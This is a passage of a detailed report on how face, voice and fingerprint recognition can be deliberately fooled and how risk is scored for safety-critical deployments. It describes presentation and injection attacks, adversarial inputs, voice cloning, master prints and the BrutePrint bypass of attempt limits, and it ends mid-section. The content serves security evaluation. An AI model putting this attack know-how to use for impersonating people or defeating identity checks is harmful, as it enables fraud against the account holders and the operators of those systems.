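# Whether safety-critical uses of face, voice and fingerprint recognition need robustness requirements against deliberate evasion

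## How biometric recognition decides, and what deliberate evasion is

Biometric recognition is the automated recognition of people from their bodies or behaviour. A sensor measures a trait, usually a face, voice or fingerprint, and software compares the measurement with a record made when the person enrolled. A password system can check whether two strings are identical, but biometric software can only check whether two measurements are similar enough to have come from one person. Errors sometimes happen by accident, and some people benefit from causing them deliberately.

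Most people encounter biometric recognition when they unlock a phone, and the same face or fingerprint check also approves payments and opens banking apps. Firms that sign up customers remotely compare a selfie with the photograph on an identity document, and some telephone banks recognise callers by voice. Governments compare faces to stop one person from getting several passports or driving licences under different names. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2025) lists this as an established use. Border posts run electronic gates, police forces compare pictures of unknown suspects with collections of known faces, and employers fit face or fingerprint readers to the doors of offices and controlled sites.

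A use is safety-critical when a wrong answer can injure people or cause serious, irreversible loss. A biometric reader that controls access to a store of dangerous pathogens is safety-critical. A phone's biometric lock usually is not, since the bank can refund money a thief takes, but it may be if the phone holds the new address of someone hiding from a violent partner. Two installations of identical software can therefore be classified differently, depending on what their decisions control. Deliberate evasion means any input that someone makes or arranges to cause a recognition system to give the wrong answer. A robustness requirement is a binding condition that the system withstand stated attacks to a stated degree, shown by a stated test.

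### One unlock, from sensor to decision

Apple's *Biometric security* describes how an iPhone recognises its owner's face. When someone raises the phone, the front camera wakes, looks for a face and checks that the eyes are open and directed at the device. The camera system then projects thousands of infrared dots onto the face and reads them to produce a depth map, along with a flat infrared image. The phone digitally signs this data and sends it to the Secure Enclave, a protected processor, where a neural network turns it into a "mathematical representation". The phone compares this with the representations stored at enrolment and unlocks if they are close enough. A second neural network, trained to spot photos and masks, runs alongside the matching.

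The representation is a list of numbers, which engineers call features. ArcFace, a widely used face model with published details, produces 512 of them for each image. A single number need not correspond to a simple trait such as the width of a nose. Training adjusts the whole list so that two pictures of one person give similar lists and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones. Before producing the list, the software has to find the face in the picture and align it, which means straightening it. Kilany and Mahfouz cite an increase in the accuracy of FaceNet, another well-known model, from 98.87% to 99.63% from alignment alone.

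Comparison is then plain arithmetic. The software scales both lists to the same overall length (in the geometric sense), multiplies them number by number and adds the products:

score = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₅₁₂b₅₁₂

Identical lists score 1 and unrelated ones score near 0. Many voice systems work the same way on a list computed from a stretch of speech. Fingerprint matchers often start from minutiae, the points where ridges end or split, though Apple's Touch ID uses the angles at which the ridges flow and discards the minutiae. For every trait, the system computes a score and accepts the person if it reaches a threshold chosen by the vendor or the operator.

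### What moving the threshold does

Suppose a phone's owner tries to unlock it five times in varying light and scores 0.82, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58 and 0.41. Five strangers try the same phone and score 0.47, 0.35, 0.22, 0.15 and 0.08. With the threshold at 0.40, the owner gets in every time, but one stranger gets in too. At 0.50, every stranger fails, but the owner also fails once. At 0.60, the owner fails twice, with no benefit, since 0.50 already keeps every stranger out. No threshold gets all ten attempts right, because the owner's lowest score is below the highest score among the strangers.

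The false match rate is how often the system matches two different people when nobody is trying to deceive it. In this example, it is 1 in 5 at the lowest setting. The false non-match rate is how often the system fails to match a person with their own stored record. Real systems have the same trade-off at much lower error rates. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests commercial fingerprint software on prints that US border officials collected at ports of entry. NIST's *MINEX III Report Card* (2026) for a matcher from Neurotechnology gives these figures for a single finger. The threshold is on the vendor's own scale.

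| Threshold | False matches per 10,000 comparisons of different people | False non-matches per 10,000 comparisons of the same person |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 | 100 | 19 |
| 15.7 | 10 | 33 |
| 28.3 | 1 | 55 |

Cutting false matches a hundredfold nearly triples the refusals, which is a worthwhile trade-off for most purposes. Face models show the same pattern. *Non-Colliding Biometric Identities for Digital Entities* (2026) measured one version of ArcFace on eight million pairs of different people. A threshold of 0.319 falsely matched 1 pair in 10,000, and a threshold of 0.448 falsely matched 1 in 100,000.

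Neither a false match rate nor a false non-match rate means much without the other, or without the name of the software and the test data. Ahmed and Imtiaz (2026), in *Beyond ROC-AUC*, ran seven freely available matchers on public test sets and set each to a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. The better of two voice models refused 5.1% of true speakers, and the weaker one refused 54.7%. Their fingerprint matcher refused 13.6%, against a third of one per cent for the commercial product in the table, which was tested on different prints. A test cannot reliably measure a false match rate much smaller than one divided by the number of comparisons between different people, so their 14,400 fingerprint comparisons could not support a claim of 1 in 10,000 the way their two million face comparisons could.

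The best commercial face software is much more accurate than the free models. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, a trade-press account of NIST's ongoing face recognition test, ranks one product just above the middle of a field of more than 350. On border photographs, that product rejected about 1.1% of true matches at a false match rate of one in a million.

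### One claimed identity, or a list of many

Verification, such as unlocking a phone, compares a person with one claimed identity, while identification searches a list of many people, as a camera does when it checks passers-by against a watchlist. A false match rate of 1 in 10,000 is reasonable for a door lock. With the same rate and a watchlist of 10,000 names, each innocent passer-by has about a 63% chance of at least one false match, if the comparisons are independent. Searches of long lists therefore need much stricter thresholds than single checks do.

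The two kinds of system also tend to attract different attacks. In impersonation, the attacker tries to be accepted as a particular enrolled person, which is the natural attack on a phone, an account or a door. In avoidance, which Kilany and Mahfouz call obfuscation, the attacker tries not to be recognised. Examples are a wanted man walking past a watchlist camera and someone applying for a second passport under a false name, who needs the search for duplicates to miss the first passport.

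Raising the threshold makes impersonation harder, because the impersonator's score has to exceed it, and avoidance easier, because the avoider's score only has to fall below it. An operator who sets a very strict threshold to spare innocent passers-by therefore also helps people avoid recognition, even though the false match rate is very low.

### Where an attacker can enter the chain

In a presentation attack, the attacker presents something false to the sensor, such as a photo, a mask, a recording or a moulded finger. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (FIDO Alliance, 2025), the rulebook by which an industry association certifies biometric products, uses the international standard's definition, which also covers mutilated fingers and attempts not to be recognised. The defence is presentation attack detection, often called liveness detection. *Liveness Detection and Robustness Against Fraud*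 (Schuckers, 2025) distinguishes it from matching, which checks whether the sample matches the stored reference, while liveness detection checks whether the sample came from a live person. A perfect copy of the right face should pass matching and fail liveness detection. Testers group fakes made in the same way into "attack species", because a detector that stops printed photos may miss 3D-printed masks.

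An injection attack bypasses the camera or microphone and feeds false images or sound directly into the system. Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard* places the entry point between data capture and signal processing. NIST's glossary entry *injection attack* lists a forged video of a user and a falsified image of an identity document as examples. The problem is worst when the camera belongs to the person being checked, as in remote identity checks on a customer's phone or laptop.

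Detection that looks for the edge of a sheet of paper or the glare of a screen fails on an injected video, which contains neither. Schuckers suggests that some of the same techniques can still help, such as shining random colours of light on the face and checking that the video changes to match, along with ordinary computer security across the whole chain. Apple's signed data and randomised sequence of captures are defences of this sort.

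A crafted input, or adversarial example, is an image or sound that someone has optimised to make a recognition model err. It targets the step that turns the image or sound into features. Kilany and Mahfouz describe changes to a face image, too small for a person to notice, that make the software mistake one person for another or fail to recognise someone enrolled in the system. Attackers do this most easily with full knowledge of the model. Without it, they can build the input against a different model, and the error sometimes carries over.

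An attacker might wear a crafted input as a printed pattern, which makes it a presentation attack as well, or inject it as a file. Anyone writing a requirement has to specify which routes it covers, because a system can resist attacks at the sensor and still be vulnerable to files injected behind it.

### What an advertised error rate measures

Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* puts the probability that a random person could unlock someone else's iPhone at less than 1 in 1,000,000. The phone requires a passcode after five failed attempts, so a stranger has at most about a 1 in 200,000 chance of unlocking it. Apple adds that the probability is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13. The one-in-a-million figure is a strong result, but it applies only to random people. Against someone who presents a model of the owner's face, the phone relies on depth sensing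 and an anti-spoofing network, and the figure does not include their failures.

Testers measure the false match rate with people who are not trying to deceive the system. Under the FIDO rules, a laboratory records volunteers using the system normally, then compares each person's recordings with other people's stored references and counts the acceptances. Specialists call this a zero-effort impostor test. The FIDO Alliance warns that its metric "does not provide any information" on how a product would behave under a dedicated attack. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), which sets NIST's rules for signing in to US government services, allows only limited use of biometrics, partly because the false match rate "does not account for active impersonation attacks". The Android Open Source Project's *Measure biometric unlock security* likewise calls the figure useful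 but insufficient for judging targeted attacks.

The numerical example above shows why a lower false match rate does not fix this. Suppose someone holds up a good likeness of the owner, and it scores 0.70 because it resembles her. It passes at a threshold of 0.50, where no stranger got in, and also at 0.60. Rejecting it would require a threshold above 0.70, where the owner herself fails three times in five. More accurate matching may even make matters worse, since software that has learned to recognise the owner in poor light and at odd angles can probably also recognise a mediocre picture of her. A buyer needs to know the attack acceptance rate, the share of attack attempts that the whole system accepts, which a laboratory can measure only by attacking the system.

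An attacker can beat the advertised false match rate without a likeness of the target. Paik, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, generated artificial faces that each resemble many people, and tuned them using paid access to the same commercial recognition service that the target system used. Against systems set to a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, with between 5 and 30 tries, the faces got in 1.75 to 9.5 times as often as a zero-effort impostor would. The absolute risk is still small, since 30 zero-effort tries at that rate succeed about 3 times in 10,000, and even the largest multiple leaves the attacker below 3 in 1,000. But people often quote the false match rate as the most an attacker can achieve, when it is meant to measure the success of an impostor who makes no effort to fool the system.

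Getting a likeness is not hard, either. Temoshok and colleagues write that biometric characteristics are not secrets, because anyone can photograph a face, people leave fingerprints on the things they touch, and a high-resolution camera can capture an iris. Liveness detection reduces the risk, they write, but the service then has to trust the sensor and software that run it. A copied trait is also harder to replace than a password. Someone whose fingerprint is copied can enrol another finger, but a person has only one face. Some techniques let an organisation revoke a stored biometric record and issue a different one from the same body, but Temoshok and colleagues note that few are available, and revoking the record does nothing about a photograph or mould that somebody already has.

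## Ways to fool voice and fingerprint recognition on purpose

A bank's telephone line receives whatever sound the caller's handset sends, and the bank does not control the microphone. A fingerprint reader is built into a phone, a laptop or a door frame, and an attacker usually has to get physical access to it. This difference explains much of how people attack voice and fingerprint recognition.

### How software represents a voice

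Speaker verification software cuts a recording into overlapping slices, each a few hundredths of a second long, and measures how strong the sound is at each frequency in each slice. A neural network condenses this grid of measurements into a single list of numbers, giving more weight to the parts that best separate one speaker from another. The software then compares the lists from two recordings using the same multiply-and-add calculation as for faces.

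Training pushes the network to ignore what a person says and keep what stays constant about how they sound, such as the resonances of the throat and mouth. A bank can therefore enrol a customer on one sentence and recognise her on another. But the list of numbers it produces holds little information about where the sound came from. The customer herself, a recording of her and a good computer imitation can all produce nearly the same list, so a voice matcher needs a separate fake detector, as a face matcher does.

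### Recordings, clones and crafted noise

The simplest attack is replay, in which the attacker plays back a recording of the target. The matcher does not stop this, because the voice really is the target's. Asking for a random phrase stops an attacker who has only an old recording. Otherwise, a detector has to pick up the faint marks that a loudspeaker and a second room leave on the sound, and those marks differ from room to room. *ASVspoof 2021* (2021), a report by the organisers of the field's main contest, found that detectors struggled with attacks in real, variable spaces.

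Cloned speech also defeats random-phrase checks. A text-to-speech program can say whatever the attacker types in a voice like the target's, and a voice conversion program makes the attacker's own speech sound like the target's. Cloning tools now need only a few seconds of the target's speech, according to *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026), and human listeners can no longer tell the best results from real recordings.

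Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three open-source programs and played the results to a speaker recognition model with a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. The model accepted 56.2% and 82.7% of the clips from the two text-to-speech programs and 43.1% of those from the voice conversion program. The lowest of these rates is more than 4,000 times the model's false match rate.

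Three details limit how widely that result applies. The abstract describes the targets as commercial verification systems, but the experiment used a research model the team had trained. The team also had 20 minutes of speech from each person, far more than a few seconds. Finally, the percentages are for a matcher with no fake detector in front of it. A careful bank would add one, but some banks might not.

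Attackers can use crafted noise, the voice equivalent of a crafted image, against the speaker model or the fake detector. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) lists a 2020 attack that raised the false acceptance rate to nearly 100% when the attacker knew the model completely. Without that knowledge, the same method could still make the model no better than guessing. A 2022 attack that built the noise on one system and used it against another succeeded up to 98.5% of the time. Most of these studies attacked older speaker models, so the latest contest, which included crafted noise for the first time, is a better guide to current detectors.

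### What the latest ASVspoof contest found

ASVspoof is a series of contests, running since 2015, in which the organisers publish real and fake speech and research teams submit detectors. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in an earlier paper also called *ASVspoof 5*, describe how the organisers made the fifth and latest contest, held in 2024, harder. Previous rounds used about 100 speakers in studio conditions, while this one used almost 2,000 volunteers with their own microphones and rooms. The people who made the fakes could tune them against stand-in matchers and detectors. The final test held about 139,000 real clips and 542,000 fake ones from 16 attacks, none of which appeared in the training data. Seven of the attacks added crafted noise.

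The organisers ranked detectors by a cost that combines two kinds of error:

cost = 1.9 × (share of real speakers rejected) + (share of fakes accepted)

The weight of 1.9 assumes that 1 clip in 20 is fake and that accepting a fake counts ten times as much as rejecting a real speaker, since (0.95 × 1) / (0.05 × 10) = 1.9. A detector that accepts every clip scores exactly 1, because it rejects no real speakers and lets in every fake, so a useful detector has to score well below 1. The organisers also reported the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of real speakers rejected equals the share of fakes accepted.

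| Detector | Lowest cost | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Better of the organisers' two baselines | 0.71 | 29.1% |
| Best entry using only the contest's data | 0.24 | 8.6% |
| Best entry allowed large models pretrained on other speech | 0.075 | 2.6% |

These costs assume the best possible threshold, which the organisers could find because they knew which clips were fake. A bank has to choose its threshold beforehand. When the organisers applied a threshold fixed in advance, the cost of the winning detector in the last row rose from 0.075 to 1.0. Its scores all lay between 0 and 1 and the threshold was below 0, so it accepted every fake. A simple rescaling largely fixed this. The third-placed team had scaled its scores properly, and its cost rose only from 0.094 to 0.138. Anyone reading a vendor's error rate should ask whether the vendor chose the threshold before or after seeing the test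 results.

A second track tested the matcher and detector together, which is closer to what a buyer needs to know. Its error score, where lower is better, also counts strangers whom the system accepts. The organisers' matcher scored 0.69 without a detector, and the best combined entry scored 0.076.

Noise crafted to fool detectors made fakes substantially harder to detect for teams that had only the contest's data. With pretrained models, these fakes were still harder to detect than ordinary ones, but by much less. The hardest attack for the teams with restricted data was an old type of synthesiser that joins snippets of recorded speech, so newer fakes were not always harder to detect.

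The most worrying result came after the contest, when four of the top five teams ran their detectors on five other collections of real and fake speech, one of them gathered from social media and video sites. On a sample of the contest's own data, their equal error rates were between 3.3% and 4.3%. On the other collections, 19 of the 20 results were above 10%, and the worst was 26.6%. Four of those five collections came from earlier ASVspoof rounds, so newer fakes cannot explain the drop. Wang and colleagues conclude that detectors learn the peculiarities of particular collections.

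Hong and colleagues saw the same thing with new generators. Their detector had an equal error rate of 0.83% on fakes from the three programs it was trained on and 24.84% on fakes from eight others. An attacker can choose a program outside the training set. The second test had only 326 clips, so the 24.84% is rough, but a difference that large is unlikely to be chance.

### What a telephone line does to detection

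Most of these tests use clean files. Telephone networks carry a narrow band of frequencies and compress the sound, which can remove the fine detail that reveals a fake. In a Microsoft study, *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues (2025) therefore tested detectors on staged calls to a bank's call centre. Eighty participants played honest customers and fraudsters. The fraudsters used cloning tools of their choice and either fed the fake directly into the call or played it through a loudspeaker.

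Detectors trained only on the usual public collections did much worse on these calls. The team then added fakes that had passed through real telephone calls, along with other processed speech, to the training data. At a setting that wrongly flags 1% of genuine callers, the best all-round detector caught 88.2% of the directly fed fakes and 76.3% of those played through a loudspeaker. The loudspeaker method is cruder but was harder to detect, perhaps because a real room and microphone hide some traces of the synthesiser. Better data also helped more than bigger models, as a small detector trained on the full mix outperformed models about 90 times its size trained only on public collections.

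Internet calls also make synthetic speech harder to detect. In *RTCFake*, Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026) sent speech through seven platforms, including Zoom, WeChat and Telegram. Their detector's equal error rate rose from 5.42% on the original files to an average of 13.79% after transmission, and to about 20% on the worst platform. These services suppress noise and echo to keep words intelligible, which also removes small traces of synthesis. Training on matched pairs of clips from before and after transmission reduced the average to 6.77%. Detectors trained only on existing public collections had equal error rates of about 30% to 51% on the untransmitted files, and a rate of 50% is equivalent to guessing.

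Compression software is also starting to make real speech harder to tell from fake. Some newer codecs, the programs that compress sound for transmission, use a neural network to rebuild the voice at the other end. Many speech generators finish with the same step, so a genuine caller's voice can carry the marks of a synthetic one. In *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), accuracy fell sharply on this kind of audio even for detectors that withstood other distortions. Some cues survive compression. In *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026), four measurements of the voice's lowest resonance gave a nearly constant error rate across seven line conditions, while a larger set of features became unstable on narrow telephone lines. The paper presents those four as a way to explain a verdict to a court or fraud investigator, and does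 not claim that they compete with the best detectors.

### Why phones store pieces of a fingerprint

The fingerprint reader on a phone is often so small that one touch covers only part of the fingertip. During enrolment, the owner presses it repeatedly at slightly different angles, and the phone stores a partial print from each touch. A later touch unlocks the phone if it matches any of these partial prints. If the phone stored only one, owners would often fail to unlock it because they had pressed a different part of the same finger.

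This convenience has a price in security. A piece contains fewer ridge endings and splits than a whole print, so pieces from two strangers are more likely to look alike by chance. Every stored piece also gives a stranger another chance to match. If p is the chance that a stranger's touch matches one stored piece, and the phone holds k fingers with m pieces each, then the chance of at least one match is

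1 − (1 − p)^(k × m), which is close to k × m × p when p is small.

Suppose p is 1 in 1,000,000 and the phone stores 10 pieces per finger. With one finger enrolled, a stranger's touch succeeds about 1 time in 100,000. With five fingers, it succeeds about 1 time in 20,000, and a stranger who gets five tries has a chance of about 1 in 4,000. The formula treats the comparisons as independent. Pieces of one finger overlap, so storing ten of them probably raises the risk somewhat less than tenfold. The formula is much more accurate for separate fingers.

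A phone that meets a limit of 1 false acceptance in 50,000 for each enrolled finger gives a stranger about 1 chance in 10,000 per touch once its owner has enrolled five. A buyer should check whether an advertised false-acceptance rate covers one finger or everything the device stores. The FIDO Alliance added a requirement about multiple stored records to a 2018 draft of its certification rules.

### Copied prints and prints that match many people

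An attacker can copy a fingerprint from a clear original, such as a mark on a glass or on the stolen phone, or from a photograph. *BrutePrint* (Chen and He, 2023) describes how the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, photographed a print and unlocked an iPhone 5S with a copy. A team at Cisco, the network equipment company, later unlocked 8 of 13 devices with copied prints within 20 tries.

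Chen and He write that liveness detection and limits on failed attempts have nearly eliminated this threat on smartphones. The Cisco result casts some doubt on that. The two iPhones that Chen and He examined allow five failures before asking for a passcode, which would have stopped many of the Cisco attacks. But several of the Android phones they examined allowed 20, in groups of five with half-minute pauses, and a Samsung allowed 50. The skill and time needed to make a good copy probably protect most owners more than the attempt limit does, but they give much less protection to someone targeted by a determined attacker.

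An attacker can also fool a fingerprint matcher without the target's print. *MasterPrint* (Roy, Memon and Ross, 2017) showed that some partial prints match many people by accident. With the matcher set to a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, trying five such prints against each user produced a match for 26% of users in one collection and 65% in another, which stored many more partial prints of each finger.

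In *DeepMasterPrints*, Bontrager and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to produce complete images of fingerprints that each match many people. A single image matched about 77% of people at a false match rate of 1 in 100 and about 23% at 1 in 1,000. Chen and He note that the figure was 1.11% at 1 in 10,000, and Google expects phones to be stricter still, at 1 in 50,000. A strict threshold therefore removes most of the danger, although 1.11% is still over 100 times the false match rate of 1 in 10,000.

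More recent work suggests that a little information about the target helps an attacker a great deal. *PrintListener* (Zhou et al., 2024) used the sound of a finger sliding across a screen to infer the general pattern of its ridges. It then used master prints chosen to suit that pattern, which matched more than a quarter of partial prints within five tries at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. All three studies used collections of prints, so an attacker would still need to get the image into a real reader.

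### Attacks on the reader and on the attempt limit

Chen and He tested ten phones and found two faults that let them get past the limit on failed fingerprint tries. Most of the phones did not count a try that ended in a technical error, even if they had already compared some prints. Four kept comparing prints while they were supposedly locked. All eight phones running Android or Huawei's HarmonyOS allowed unlimited tries, and the two iPhones allowed 15 where Apple intended five.

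The same eight phones sent fingerprint images from the reader to the processor without encryption. With about 15 dollars' worth of parts, a device between the two could therefore replace the live image with one from a stored collection. This injection attack needs no false finger. It failed on the iPhones, which encrypt that link. On the one phone where the team carried out the whole process, stored prints adapted to the style of the phone's reader never triggered liveness detection.

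If an attacker has unlimited tries, the false match rate determines only how long the attack takes. At a rate of 1 in 50,000 and one print per second, the attack takes 50,000 seconds on average, or 13.9 hours. With five fingers enrolled, it takes 2.8 hours. Both times match the slowest estimates that Chen and He give for six phones, and their fastest is 40 minutes. These times are calculations, and a phone with a more accurate matcher would take longer to unlock. The attacker needs to keep the phone for hours with its back cover off, which is realistic if the phone was stolen or confiscated but unlikely if its owner put it down for a minute.

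In 2023, Blackwing Intelligence, a security firm that Microsoft had asked to examine fingerprint sign-in, bypassed it on three laptops, made by Dell, Lenovo and Microsoft. On these laptops, the fingerprint reader does the matching and sends the result to the computer. The researchers got the computers to accept results that they controlled. Microsoft had designed a protocol to protect this exchange, but it was not switched on in two of the three laptops.

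Chen and He proposed counting interrupted fingerprint attempts and encrypting the link to the reader. The phones they tested ran Android 8 to 11, HarmonyOS 2 or iOS 14, which newer versions have since replaced, so the results are weak evidence about phones on sale today. A software update can correct the counting, but the reader must also support encryption, so owners of older phones may never get it. For a current model, the maker has to say whether it has both protections.

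### Face, voice and fingerprint compared

| | Getting a copy | Detecting the fake | Attacking from a distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | A photograph, which most people have online | Depends on the sensor: a depth camera excludes flat pictures that an ordinary camera may accept | Possible where the check uses the customer's own camera |
| Voice | A few seconds of recorded speech | 2.6% error at best in a contest, mostly above 10% on unfamiliar collections | Possible over any telephone line |
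| Fingerprint | A clear mark on a surface, or a close photograph | Copies unlocked 8 of 13 devices in Cisco's test | Rarely possible, since the attacker needs the reader or the device |

Voice recognition is more vulnerable than face or fingerprint recognition. Voices are easy to copy, and detectors perform poorly on unfamiliar fakes. An attacker with a voice-cloning program can phone a bank and impersonate a thousand customers, one call at a time. If 1% of those calls succeed, ten customers lose money. NIST's sign-in rules do not accept voice recognition. Face recognition is also vulnerable in remote identity checks, where the attacker controls the camera, but much less so on a phone with a built-in depth camera.

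Fingerprints are the hardest of the three to attack in bulk, because each attempt requires a device and often hours of work. They are weaker against someone close by. A violent partner can handle the victim's phone and everything she touches, and can press her finger to the reader while she sleeps, without needing a fake. An ordinary fingerprint reader gives no protection in that situation, whereas the iPhone's face recognition gives some because it checks the owner's eyes.

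## Assessing the risk in a particular deployment

A laboratory can measure how often a fingerprint reader accepts fakes, but the danger also depends on what the reader guards and who wants to get past it. A gym that fits the reader to its lockers and a chemical plant that fits it to a control room can read the same test report and rightly reach different decisions. Whoever has to decide should answer six questions:

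1. What does a match release, and whom does each kind of error harm?
2. What else would an attacker have to get past?
3. Does a method that works once open one device or many accounts?
4. How much time, skill and equipment does the attack take?
5. How likely is it to succeed in the number of tries the system allows?
6. What evidence is there that people attempt it?

Starting with harm keeps a team from working on attacks that nobody would gain from. The 2025 European standard summarised in iTeh Standards' *Guidelines on a sectoral cybersecurity assessment* follows a similar order for whole industries. It moves from business processes to consequences to likelihood, then uses the attacker's capability to choose protections.

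### What a match releases, and what else stands in the way

A wrong acceptance on a bank's sign-up page gives a criminal an account in the name of someone who may never have dealt with the bank. That person did not choose the system and cannot opt out of it. On a phone, the owner bears the loss but can turn face unlock off. With a watchlist camera, the security failure is a missed match, which lets a wanted man through, while a false match gets an innocent traveller stopped. Wrong refusals are usually a nuisance, such as a customer having to take a second selfie, but one that keeps an engineer out of a control room during an emergency is much more serious.

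Few systems rely on the biometric check alone. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations*, part of its guidance on enrolling people for online services, lists other safeguards. An organisation can check the details on a document against an official source, send a confirmation code, notify the real person at a confirmed address, search death records, and look for unusual patterns in traffic and transactions.

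A barrier should count only if it would still be difficult for an attacker who can beat the biometric check. A code sent to a phone number that the applicant has just typed in does little to stop a fraudster with many SIM cards. A letter to an address from an official register is much better, because it reaches the victim. The consequences of failure for the attacker also matter. An impostor who fails at a staffed border desk may be arrested, while one who fails on a website can try again under another name.

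The scale of a possible attack often matters more than anything else on the list. Temoshok and colleagues warn in NIST's sign-in rules that attacks can reach more people when a central service does the comparing. When a phone compares faces on the device, each break-in gives the attacker one phone. An attacker who finds a way past a bank's central face check can use it against every customer from anywhere. However, the operator of a central service can look across all the attempts and may notice, for example, that thirty applicants share the same living-room wall. The operator can also change the software overnight.

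### Scoring the attacker's effort

Security evaluators have a points system for effort, which they call attack potential. It comes from the Common Criteria, an international scheme under which laboratories evaluate security products. Henniger, in *On security evaluation of fingerprint recognition systems*, a 2010 talk, set out the points:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 4 for a month, 10 for three months, 17 for six months, 19 for longer |
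| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 3 if proficient, 6 for an expert, 8 for several experts |
| Knowledge of the system | 0 if public, 3 if restricted, 7 if sensitive, 11 if critical |
| Access to the system | 0 if unlimited, 1 if easy, 4 if moderate, 10 if difficult |
| Equipment | 0 if standard, 4 if specialised, 7 if bespoke, 9 for several bespoke items |

The evaluator adds up the points, and a higher total means a harder attack. An attack scores 5 if a practised amateur (3) with easy access to the reader (1) can copy a fingerprint within a week (1), using public information and ordinary equipment (0 each). If beating the same reader with the same access (1) takes an expert (6) two months (10) and specialised equipment (4), the attack scores 21. On the scale in *Risk management-based security evaluation model for telemedicine systems*, up to 9 points is basic, 10 to 13 enhanced-basic, 14 to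 19 moderate, 20 to 24 high, and 25 or more beyond high.

Evaluators use the scale as a pass mark. Under the evaluation manual of the Common Criteria (2022), a product assessed at one of the lower levels fails if an attacker with basic potential can break it. If only a stronger attacker could exploit a weakness, the product can still pass, and the evaluator records the weakness as a "residual" vulnerability. Buyers who expect a determined attacker should ask for the list of residual vulnerabilities as well as the certificate. Evaluators may also disregard a weakness that the device's surroundings prevent attackers from exploiting, for instance because only authorised staff can reach the device. A buyer who puts the same device in a public lobby loses that protection.

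ISO/IEC 19989, *Information security — Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems* (2020), extends the method to biometrics, and its annex on attack potential is binding. *European requirements for biometric products*, a working draft from about 2024 by the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), builds on that standard and gives the weights in detail, although they may have changed since.

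Under the CEN draft, evaluators score each attack once for devising it and again for repeating it against a real target, then add the two scores. They also give points for how hard it is to obtain the target's face, voice or fingerprint, and for whether anyone is watching. A total of 10 to 19 rates the attack as basic, 20 to 29 as enhanced-basic, 30 to 39 as moderate, and 40 or more as high. Below 10, the attack is too easy to earn a rating. The editors were still discussing a further factor for how easily one successful attack leads to many, including whether it should carry negative points.

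The FIDO Alliance simplifies all this for consumer products. It drops knowledge and access, on the grounds that an attacker can simply buy the product and study it. The remaining factors sort attacks into three levels:

| Level | Time | Skill | Equipment | Getting the target's trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Up to a day | Layman | Standard | Easy, such as a photo from social media |
| B | Up to a week | Proficient | Standard or specialised | Moderate, such as a video of the person |
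| C | More than a week | Expert | Specialised or bespoke | Difficult, such as a 3D scan of the face |

An attack's hardest factor determines its level, so an attack that takes an amateur an hour is still Level B if it needs a good video of the target. FIDO's laboratories test six attack species from Level A, eight from Level B and none from Level C. That is reasonable for a phone, but a control room may well face Level C attacks, and a FIDO certificate is no evidence of how well the system would resist them.

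Giving an attack points for the knowledge it requires can make a product look more secure than it is when the attack is a crafted input. An input built on another model sometimes works on the product's model too. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) add in *Beyond Vulnerabilities* that an attacker who sees only a model's answers can develop an attack through repeated queries. Keeping the model secret therefore protects a vendor less than the points suggest, especially if the service answers unlimited queries.

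### How AI has changed the scores

Generative AI has quickly made several attacks easier, as the FIDO rules show. Deepfake videos, which are realistic fake recordings of a person made with AI, entered the test procedures in 2023. The 2025 edition rates a video animated from one photograph with a cheap tool as Level A, and one made from several photographs or video frames as Level B. The description of Level C still includes animating a flat photograph with sophisticated software, so nearly the same fake appears at both Level A and Level C. The FIDO Alliance expects ratings to change as knowledge of attacks spreads.

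Some ratings are probably out of date. The same edition puts cheap voice synthesisers that work from short recordings at Level B. Cloning tools now need only a few seconds of speech, so an amateur with an ordinary computer can copy a voice in an afternoon, which meets every condition for Level A.

Good source material is also getting easier to obtain. India's Home Ministry warned in June 2026 that criminals use deceptive video calls to collect people's faces, then make deepfakes that can pass face checks, liveness detection and video identity checks (IANS, 2026, *AI Deepfakes Threaten Financial Systems*). The advisory gives no count of cases, but such a call gives the attacker the kind of video that FIDO treats as moderately hard to get. Lacking expensive machines is also less of an obstacle than it seems, because commercial services can make sophisticated masks to order, as Germany's Federal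 Office for Information Security commented on the CEN draft.

Ready-made tools can greatly lower an attack's score even when the product has not changed. An attack on a remote identity check with face-swapping software, which puts the victim's face over the attacker's in live video, shows this, using the CEN draft's weights and ratings assumed for illustration. Without ready-made tools, an expert (5) with specialised equipment (2) might need three weeks to devise the attack (6). Each repetition might then take a skilled person (2) most of a day (3) with the same equipment (4), plus some tuning to the target system (2). The total is 24, or enhanced-basic. With ready-made tools, a skilled person (2) might devise the attack in two days (2), and an amateur could repeat it within an hour, with only the tuning (2) adding to the score. That total is 6, which is too low to rate.

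AI agents, which carry out long series of steps on a computer by themselves, should mostly make attacks easier to repeat. NIST's guidance treats AI as a way to scale up known threats, such as mass automated enrolment, rather than as a separate threat. A fraudster applying under many names has to manage devices, phone numbers, documents and appointments, and an agent could do much of that clerical work. This is an inference from how the attacks work, and none of the incidents described below shows an agent doing it. Agents help much less with attacks that require someone to be physically present at the reader. Generative AI has therefore changed the risk most for remote face and voice checks, and least for fingerprint readers on doors.

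An assessment from 2023 may therefore be wrong even if the deployment hasn't changed. When Common Criteria evaluators assess a product built from parts that have already passed, they normally don't have to re-examine old, publicly known weaknesses, but they must if new technology has made an attack significantly easier. An operator should review its own assessment in the same circumstances.

### The chance of success over several tries

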